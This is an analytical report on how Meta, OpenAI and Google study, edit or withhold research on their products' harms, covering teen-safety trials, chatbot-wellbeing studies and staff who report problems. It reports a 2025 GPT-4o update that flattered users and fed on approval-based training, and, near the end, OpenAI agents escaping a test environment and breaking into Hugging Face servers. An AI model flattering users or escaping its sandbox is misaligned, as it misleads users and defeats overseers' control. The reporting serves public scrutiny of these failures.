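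Williams found probable cause, a much lower standard than proof of fraud. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That reply does not rule out the other things the judge described, because a researcher could narrow a study or restrict who sees a finding without destroying anything.

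*No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026, deciding that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users. In July the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn Williams's ruling. The appeal judges found no "clear and indisputable error", according to U.S. Chamber (2026), the website of a business lobby that had supported Meta in the case. They declined to step in early, but did not necessarily agree with her.

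### The presentation for Instagram's chief

In July 2023, Instagram staff who worked on teenagers' wellbeing prepared slides for a meeting with Mosseri and Max Eulenstein, the head of product. Company lawyers edited the slides beforehand. The details emerged on 25 August 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California, where states were suing Meta for allegedly misleading the public about its products' safety. At that day's hearing, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers released the full text of a staff chat. She ruled that Meta had wrongly withheld parts of it as legal advice, because the lawyers had been giving business advice.

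The lawyers removed statistics about what teenagers saw. According to MLex (2026), teenagers came across content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* describes the categories differently and applies the 2.5 figure to suicide and self-injury as well as eating disorders. These ratios measure exposure rather than harm, and they don't show how common the content was. A ratio of 2.5 could mean that adults saw it in two of every 10,000 posts and teenagers in five. The head of Instagram would still need to know the ratios.

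The lawyers also changed wording, turning "Teens and parents are worried about social media" into a statement that they "care deeply" about it. One employee guessed that the lawyers did not want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify, and another wrote that the purpose was to "avoid more facebook files". Both were guessing at other people's motives, but one employee also copied in an instruction from a company lawyer, who wanted the slides to create "no litigation exposure risk for Max or Adam".

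Mosseri testified that this was "all news to me" and that he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information. He said lawyers reviewed such work because it often had legal implications. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said he was surprised because nobody had told him to "hide data from leadership" before. But he also testified that he could give leaders the figures aloud, that the slides linked to reports containing them, and that the team put removed material back later in the presentation. He said the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024.

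It is therefore unclear whether the edits kept Instagram's leaders from learning anything. If Fogu is right, the edits made little difference to the company's decision. They would mainly have left people who read the slides later, such as regulators and judges, with less evidence of what the executives knew. The staff had measured and analysed exposure without apparent interference, and the lawyers then altered the version that went to the leaders.

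### A safety feature that few teenagers used

Even a finding that reaches managers intact may not change the product. Instagram's "Take a Break" feature reminds people to stop scrolling, but at first users had to turn it on themselves. Engadget reports company data showing that 1.8% of users initially turned it on, though Fogu said he was unsure of the figure's accuracy. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team, testified that early uptake among teenagers was 0.165% and later rose to 0.2%. MLex quotes an internal 2023 document that called the opt-in strategy "ineffective" at reducing problematic use. Surveys had found that only 33% of teenagers knew the feature existed.

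Volichenko's team argued that Instagram should turn the feature on automatically for younger teenagers, but managers refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko testified, referring to measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). Meta made the feature the default for teenagers in 2024, after the states sued. According to The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*, the states argued that Meta had kept quiet about its weak safety tools and launched an effective version only under legal pressure.

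Mosseri called the early uptake disappointing but objected to the focus on one feature among many. He argued that a small share of active users does not make a feature a failure, since only about one person in 50 posts a photo or video to Instagram on a given day. The comparison is weak because millions of people can enjoy one person's post, while a reminder to take a break helps only the person who receives it.

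Counting safety features is even less informative than counting studies. When the states sued, Meta said publicly that it had developed more than 30 tools to support safety and families. Wynter complained to a colleague at the time that these tools did not match what the states were alleging. A parent who heard the number could not have known that one of the tools had almost no teenage users.

### Verdicts and settlements

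Meta lost two jury trials in the same week of March 2026, Fortune (2026) reports. In Los Angeles, the jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a 20-year-old plaintiff, KGM, who described becoming addicted to social media as a child. It awarded $6 million in total. Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). In August, a court in the New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm to young people (Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026)).

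The Oakland trial ended when Meta settled claims by 47 states the day after Mosseri testified. PBS News reported a settlement of $17 billion in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), and Ortutay, Chan and Huamani later reported up to $18 billion in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*. Tennessee's case also ended in a settlement (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*). Because both cases settled, neither trial produced a ruling on whether Meta's handling of its research was deceptive.

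The states' settlement did not resolve the separate lawsuits by school districts and individual users, or Meta's appeal in Los Angeles. In late October Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff during another trial (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026)).

These outcomes are weak evidence about how social media affects teenagers in general. The Los Angeles jury decided one person's case, and companies settle for many reasons. Bartlett disputed any causal link between social media and teenagers' mental health problems, and Meta's lawyers pressed an expert for the states on whether research had established one, as reported in Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026).

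### Would publication mislead the public?

Meta's best argument for keeping its research private is that outsiders distort it. A senior data analyst at the company told the Tennessee jury that Meta should not release its user research, because he had seen such work get "misinterpreted and misrepresented" after a famous leak (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*).

There is evidence for this. It is easy to misread the slide about teenage girls as giving a figure for all girls. Sattizahn's 44% includes rudeness, which makes it less alarming than it sounds. Reports of the trials contain similar slips. The Daily Journal directly quotes Volichenko's testimony that a manager had told him his team "exists partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". Ortutay reported for the Associated Press that the team's purpose was "primarily" to protect the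 company, which is a much stronger claim.

However, people misread leaked research partly because they see only fragments of it. If Meta had published the full study of teenage girls, including its questions and sample, other researchers could have corrected the misreading within days. The child psychologist Parker Huston, whom Tennessee paid about $40,000 as an expert witness, testified that seeing some of Meta's internal studies would have helped him treat patients.

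The argument also applies only to publication, so it doesn't justify removing questions from a survey, or statistics from slides for the company's own executives. Meta doesn't apply it consistently either. Zuckerberg cited favourable research to Congress. On the same day as the analyst's evidence, Bartlett told the Tennessee jury that Meta funds studies of young people's wellbeing at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere through the Center for Open Science, and has given data to researchers at Oxford. MLex (2026) quotes him describing this as "a commitment to transparency". Meta deserves some credit for that work. But a company that publicises favourable studies and withholds unfavourable ones because people might misunderstand them will mislead the public more than a few careless headlines would. It could avoid this by deciding which studies to publish before it knows their results.

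### Do courts punish companies for looking?

The verdicts may also discourage companies from studying harm at all. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, a news report from the week of the March verdicts, notes that internal research and leaked documents were key evidence in both cases and warns that technology companies may curtail such studies. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* considers this especially important for AI tools, whose long-term effects on users remain largely unknown.

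Sattizahn's testimony supports the worry. He said that Meta responded to the 2021 leak by restricting research, and that lawyers told him some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for the company to have the knowledge. This is the incentive, described earlier, not to investigate.

But knowing less may not protect companies from liability. The Los Angeles jury also held Google liable, and TikTok and Snapchat settled before that trial, although the school districts' allegations against all three are less detailed than those against Meta. The comparison is rough, because the products differ and nobody outside these companies knows how much research each has done. Hiding evidence is also risky. The edits to the 2023 presentation were supposed to protect executives from litigation, but the chat about those edits became evidence against the company.

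Companies' incentives also depend on what a plaintiff has to prove. The states accused Meta of telling people that its products were safe when its leaders knew otherwise. A company that had published its findings and warned its users would have a good defence to that charge, though it could still be liable for a harmful design. A company that had never studied the harm could also defend itself by saying that it did not know about it. The law therefore gives companies a reason to publish their findings, but much less reason to do the research.

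## How do chatbot companies measure effects on their users?

OpenAI has measured the effects of its chatbot, ChatGPT, on users in four main ways. It has scored the model's replies to test conversations, collected users' ratings, analysed conversation logs and, in one published trial, followed people for several weeks. Only the trial tracked how the same people fared over time. The other methods are quicker and cheaper, and in April 2025 OpenAI relied on them to approve an update that it withdrew within days.

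### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it got through the company's checks.

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are benchmarks on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran safety checks, which mostly concerned malicious users but included the model's answers about suicide and health. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, whose reactions suggested they liked it.

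Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because the users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the model's sycophancy because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for replies that score well on several signals. For this update it had added a signal based on such ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Because training and the test both relied partly on users' approval, a model that had learned to flatter users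 would do well in both.

OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before launch, although it had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for the model discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

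OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days after the release and then restored the earlier version. It promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give testers' impressions more weight, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the numbers looked good. It had not announced this update, and said it would announce small updates in future. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

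In its account, the company is frank about a bad decision, but it gives no test scores and does not say how many users took part in the A/B test or how many testers had doubts. Outsiders therefore can't judge how strong the warning was.

### Following people for four weeks

A month before the faulty update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial that followed people over time. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who finished received $100.

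The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but they also socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it. The researchers note that holidays or the season could have caused the changes.

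People who used the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial scores. For each additional standard deviation of daily use, emotional dependence was 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale, and loneliness was 0.03 points higher on a four-point scale. These differences are small. The researchers also did not assign people to heavy or light use, so people who became lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more.

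The comparison between voice and text was randomised. Among people who used the chatbot for equal lengths of time, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text, though this advantage faded with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. However, the engaging voice also led people to talk for longer, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. A comparison at equal times leaves out any harm from those extra minutes, so a company deciding whether to offer the voice also needs to know the combined effect.

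Only 981 people, or 39% of those enrolled, finished the study and met its rules on daily use and surveys. The nine groups remained similar in size, which suggests that no one version drove away many more people than the others. The people who finished could still differ from those who dropped out, for example if people who found the chatbot upsetting were more likely to leave. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

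### What conversation logs added

OpenAI was able to use its own records to study heavier use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) used a language model to search more than three million conversations for 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations.

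The researchers examined about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most rarely or never showed any given sign, but the signs appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. An average across users would have hidden this group, and a trial of 981 people might include very few of them.

The logs alone could also have misled OpenAI about the effect of voice. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of the signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where people could not choose their version, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice produced more of them. The likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which an analyst with only the logs might have mistaken for an effect of voice itself.

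OpenAI also surveyed users and received 4,076 responses. People who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more of the emotional signs in their conversations, which suggests that the automated method detects something real. Only about 400 people had both survey answers and enough conversations in English for this comparison. The survey also appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although the voice mode was at first available only on phones.

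### What working with the company allowed

Seven of the trial's authors worked at MIT and four at OpenAI. The partnership let the researchers change ChatGPT's personality, switch off its voice for some participants and record every conversation, with consent. Academics working without OpenAI could have built their own chatbot but not altered ChatGPT itself. The team registered its research questions in advance, which made it harder to replace an unwelcome outcome with a more favourable one. It also published the link between heavy use and dependence.

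OpenAI removed personal details from the conversations before giving them to MIT. This was a sensible protection, but it meant the academics relied on the company to prepare their data. The analysis of the wider logs is even harder to check. OpenAI released the instructions it gave the language model, so others can reuse the method, but they cannot run it on the same conversations.

The most important limit, stated in both papers, was the lack of a comparison with people who used no chatbot. Comparing versions of ChatGPT helps OpenAI choose between them, but finding out whether people would be better off without ChatGPT would require an experiment like those in which people deactivated their Facebook or Instagram accounts.

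### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many of the company's users showed signs of serious distress. It also reported that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had greatly reduced poor replies. The table gives the main figures.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
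|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in poor replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Acceptable replies on hard test cases, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The suicide figure in the first row covers users whose conversations included explicit signs of possible planning or intent. A rate of 0.15% means 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. Some users appear in more than one column.

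OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation and searched ChatGPT's traffic for matches. It warns that small differences in method can change the results a lot because such conversations are so rare. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users are in danger, and that a detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 1,200 people correctly and 1,000 by mistake, for a reported rate of 0.22%. If engineers then halve the rate of false alarms, the reported rate will fall by almost a quarter, to 0.17%, even though no user's condition has changed.

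The figures also don't measure ChatGPT's effect on its users. A count of people showing signs of mania in a given week includes some who were ill before they opened the app. It may also include some who became worse during long conversations and some who sought treatment because the chatbot suggested it.

OpenAI measured the claimed improvement using its own definitions of a good reply. It also used those definitions to train the model, so a higher score partly means that the model had learned them. The clinicians' reviews are a better check, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians. More than 170 clinicians helped in some way, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies.

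The clinicians also found gains, but often smaller ones than the automated test did. For psychosis and mania, the share of unacceptable replies fell from 73% to 8% on the automated test, a reduction of almost 90%, while the clinicians found a reduction of 39%. For suicide and self-harm, the reductions were much closer, at 61% on the automated test and 52% in the clinicians' ratings. The comparisons are not exact, because the automated test measured gains over GPT-5's August version and the clinicians measured gains over GPT-4o. But that difference makes the gap more puzzling, because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the gain over the older model should have been larger.

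Clinicians also disagreed about what counts as a poor reply. They reached the same verdict in 71–77% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two verdicts at random. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the agreement rate, since it shows how uncertain these judgments are.

To tell whether users are becoming safer, outsiders need figures from several dates, produced in the same way. OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools will change. It could solve this by applying the old and new methods to the same month's conversations and publishing both results. Human reviewers are unlikely to make up for the lack of comparable figures. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

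### What a test of replies leaves out

AI developers describe their safety tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers the October update. Its tests of mental health and emotional reliance score the model's replies but do not track effects on users over time.

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its earlier models had handled badly. This is a good way to find faults, but the company states that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If a model scores 92%, the share of distressed users who get a bad answer could be much lower than 8%, or higher if real users raise problems that OpenAI did not anticipate.

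These tests measure a chatbot's outputs, so they cannot show whether a person called the hotline or felt worse the next morning. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations, and in October it reported more than 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. Longer tests should catch more failures, but they would still not measure effects on the user. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, Dupré (2026) reports on a paper that linked emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment and worsening mental health symptoms.

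### Outside tests of ChatGPT for Teens

Outside testers usually lack access to users' conversations, so they also tend to score replies, but they can choose different questions. Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's use of technology, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with a Stanford mental health laboratory. In November, less than a month after OpenAI's announcement, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's announcement, which concentrated on emergencies and emotional reliance.

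In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, had just tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts, so it repeated the same prompts after the launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), draws on more than 4,000 prompts in all and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s.

Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical service. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

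| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six replies and could easily be chance, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. The fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance. Referrals fell most for depression, from 63% to 3%, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings did not necessarily cause these changes. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges this, and adds that it did not measure how often its scorers agreed.

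The headline rating is harsher than many of the detailed findings. ChatGPT generally refused to explain methods of self-harm or take part in sexual role-play, and the clinical reviewers judged much of its advice sound. But the Institute gives its worst safety rating to any product that recognises fewer than 95% of crises in any of five severe categories, and ChatGPT fell below that threshold in three. A strict threshold is defensible when a missed crisis could end in a teenager's death, but a parent who saw only the rating might think that ChatGPT was encouraging self-harm, which the testers did not generally find.

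The sharpest dispute is over alerts to parents. Testers posing as teenagers used more than a dozen new accounts to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and no linked parent account received an alert. An account that the testers had used for weeks did produce alerts. The Institute inferred that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations.

OpenAI offered a different explanation, telling the Institute that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active, "making their findings inaccurate". The delay could also explain why the older account worked, since it had probably been linked for much longer. The Institute replied that some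 of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but it did not say how many. Ten such accounts sending no alerts would be much stronger evidence against OpenAI's explanation than one.

The delay is a problem for parents in either case. OpenAI mentioned the three-hour wait on its help page only after the Institute raised the issue. Before then, a parent who had just linked an account would have had no reason to doubt that the alerts were on.

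OpenAI's objection to another test is stronger. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, said they were 13 and waited seven days for ChatGPT to apply its teen protections, but it never did. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its system can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age and applies some weaker protections in the meantime. A test longer than two weeks could have shown whether ChatGPT would eventually apply the teen protections.

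OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in crisis hotline information displayed to under-18s during the period. The company can see far more conversations than any tester, so it could be right that the Institute's prompts were unrepresentative. But the number of hotline messages might have risen only because more teenagers were using ChatGPT, or because more of them were in trouble. Some of the additional referrals might also have been unnecessary. The Institute's testers received a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish the share of teenagers in crisis who were shown a hotline before and after the launch, and explain how it identified them.

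Common Sense Media campaigns for stronger protections for children, which may give it a reason to emphasise failures. It also receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews, as ABC News notes, which could lead it to play failures down. The Institute let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave it no say over the findings, and OpenAI did not get a good rating despite the funding. The Institute has asked OpenAI to share its internal safety results and to give independent evaluators data and access before and after each release.

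## Can staff report harm that their employer would rather not find?

Employees who think a product is harming people can usually tell a manager, but many cannot make the company investigate, delay a launch or publish the result. If they then go outside the company, whistleblower laws protect only some of them. Outsiders depend on people who speak out, and learned much of what they know about Meta's research from former staff such as Arturo Béjar and Jason Sattizahn.

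### What employees told researchers

Three interview studies describe what happens when employees raise concerns. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) spoke in late 2019 to 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on "responsible AI", which includes checking whether a product treats some groups unfairly. Eleven did this work voluntarily, on top of their official jobs. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work, which were not limited to AI, and interviewed 21 of them.

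Few of Ali's interviewees met open hostility. Product teams mostly liked the idea of ethics work but stopped supporting it when it threatened a launch date. Company leaders set those dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams also often asked for ethics advice only after they had trained a model, when any change had to be rushed. The work went better when teams asked during early design.

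Companies also judged staff by numbers that ethics work rarely improves. Rakova's interviewees often had to describe their results in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers, and some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none. One of Ali's interviewees, called James in the study, had been an intern at a company that depended on user engagement. His team needed evidence linking the platform to real-world harm that was strong enough to convince the company it would lose more money by ignoring the problem than by restraining the product. James never saw evidence that strong, and a serious harm could fail this test simply because it cost the company nothing.

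Most ethics staff could advise on a launch but not stop it, so they relied on persuasion. One staff member avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This may work for speech recognition that fails on some accents, because fixing it also pleases customers. It is less likely to work when the harm comes from a feature that customers find hard to stop using. Frequent reorganisations also separated ethics staff from the colleagues they had won over; James, for example, had three bosses in three months.

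Staff without authority could still be responsible for reporting harm. Dave, an interviewee who had started his company's ethics programme, left because he expected to be the one who would find a problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Some managers saw no need for such staff. A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never had to consult its fairness team and that ethical issues "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms.

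How an organisation responds to a report of harm also depends on what it or its client would have to give up. One engineer told Widder and colleagues about reporting an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes, which led to a big investigation. The same engineer objected when a client wanted to round off map coordinates, because the rounding could have wrongly denied people flood insurance. The client did not care, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and the engineer resigned. Another engineer, at a payday lender, saw no point in complaining because the problem was the business itself.

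Personal circumstances affected who spoke up. Engineers with savings found it easier to refuse work than those with families to support or migrants who might have to leave the United States soon after losing a job. Several of Ali's interviewees thought that people from marginalised backgrounds were often the most committed to ethics work and took the greatest risks.

A few of Ali's interviewees worked at companies with better arrangements, where product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee had to approve any sensitive use. These interviewees mostly liked the system, which depends less on one person's ability to win over colleagues.

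A later survey does not suggest that the problem has gone away. IT Brew (2026) reports that, in a 2024 survey of 421 developers, over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most would turn a blind eye if put in a compromising position. The survey asked different questions from the interview studies, so it cannot show whether conditions have improved.

### Google's review of sensitive research

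Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and had worked on the Gender Shades study of facial analysis. She left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper described risks of large language models, a type of model that Google's search engine already relied on. These risks included the bias the models absorb from their training text, their energy use and their power to mislead people.

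Gebru says that Google fired her, but Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, wrote in an email quoted by VentureBeat, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), Dean told staff that the paper ignored relevant research, such as work on reducing models' energy use and bias. He also said that the authors had given Google only a day to review it, and that Gebru had threatened to leave unless the company met certain conditions.

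Dean may have been right that the draft left out relevant research, but that was an odd reason to stop a paper. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. The draft cited 128 works, and the conference had its own reviewers to judge whether that was enough. The paper came out in March 2021.

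The evidence that Google influenced other papers is clearer, because reporters saw a draft and internal messages. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) describes a new rule that researchers should consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects, including recommender systems and bias in Google's own services. The draft of one paper on recommender systems raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The published version said instead that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and it left out all references to Google's products.

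The manager had added that the authors should not hide from the "real challenges". Google declined to comment on the Reuters story, but Dean had said that its researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. As with Meta's 180 studies of virtual reality, readers cannot tell from the total what happened to unwelcome research. Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. It could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the same review.

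### Meta's automated risk reviews

Until 2025, human reviewers assessed almost all of Meta's new features for risks to privacy, risks to children and the spread of harmful content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the steps the team must take to address them. The team itself then confirms that it has taken those steps. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

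Meta's old reviewers had the authority that most of Ali's interviewees lacked, because a feature could not reach billions of users unless the reviewers approved it. The new system relies on answers from people who want to launch a feature. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritise privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

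Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that experts still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

Such audits can improve the system without stopping most of its mistakes. Suppose Meta automates 18,000 reviews a year and one in 200 misses a serious risk, which makes 90 mistakes. If experts check a random 5% of the decisions, they would find four or five of the 90. They could use those to estimate the error rate and correct the software, but the features with the other 85 or so missed risks would reach users.

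In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, explained that technology could now handle routine processes, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the cuts at about 100 jobs.

Protti (2026) argues in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the change has made reviews faster and more accurate. He writes that AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on the hardest problems. But he gives no error rates, and does not say whether an expert checks every decision or only a sample. Software may well apply known rules more consistently than people who process tens of thousands of reviews a year, but applying known rules is only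 part of the job. An employee close to the old process told Allyn and Bond that reviewers provided "the human perspective of how things can go wrong".

### Departures and dismissals at OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). In a parting message, he complained that his team had more or less become the company's advocacy arm. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which summarises a WIRED investigation, says that OpenAI had grown "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this. The chief economist, who managed the research, reported to the executive in charge of global affairs. His team had recently announced that AI could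 save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

WIRED also reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions to the problems of AI as well as raise them. That is a reasonable aim, but OpenAI could publish a finding about job losses while working on a solution. Gizmodo's account does not identify a study that OpenAI withheld, so the charge is hard to test. The earlier departure of Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research, is weaker evidence than it first appears. He left in 2024 after publishing constraints had "become too much", but he blamed the number of angles from which people reviewed the work of such a high-profile company and did not say that OpenAI was hiding bad news.

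The sharpest dispute began with a security failure in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in the nonprofit evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By early October OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

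OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

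Both sides could be partly right, because a company can have a sensible rule about confidential material and still enforce it more strictly against people who cause it trouble. An outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rule prohibited and how OpenAI had treated other staff who broke it to judge. OpenAI did not give those details.

The METR investigation was about security rather than users' wellbeing, but evaluators of either need insiders to tell them which records exist and which explanations to doubt. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals would make their former colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

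### How often do companies suppress findings?

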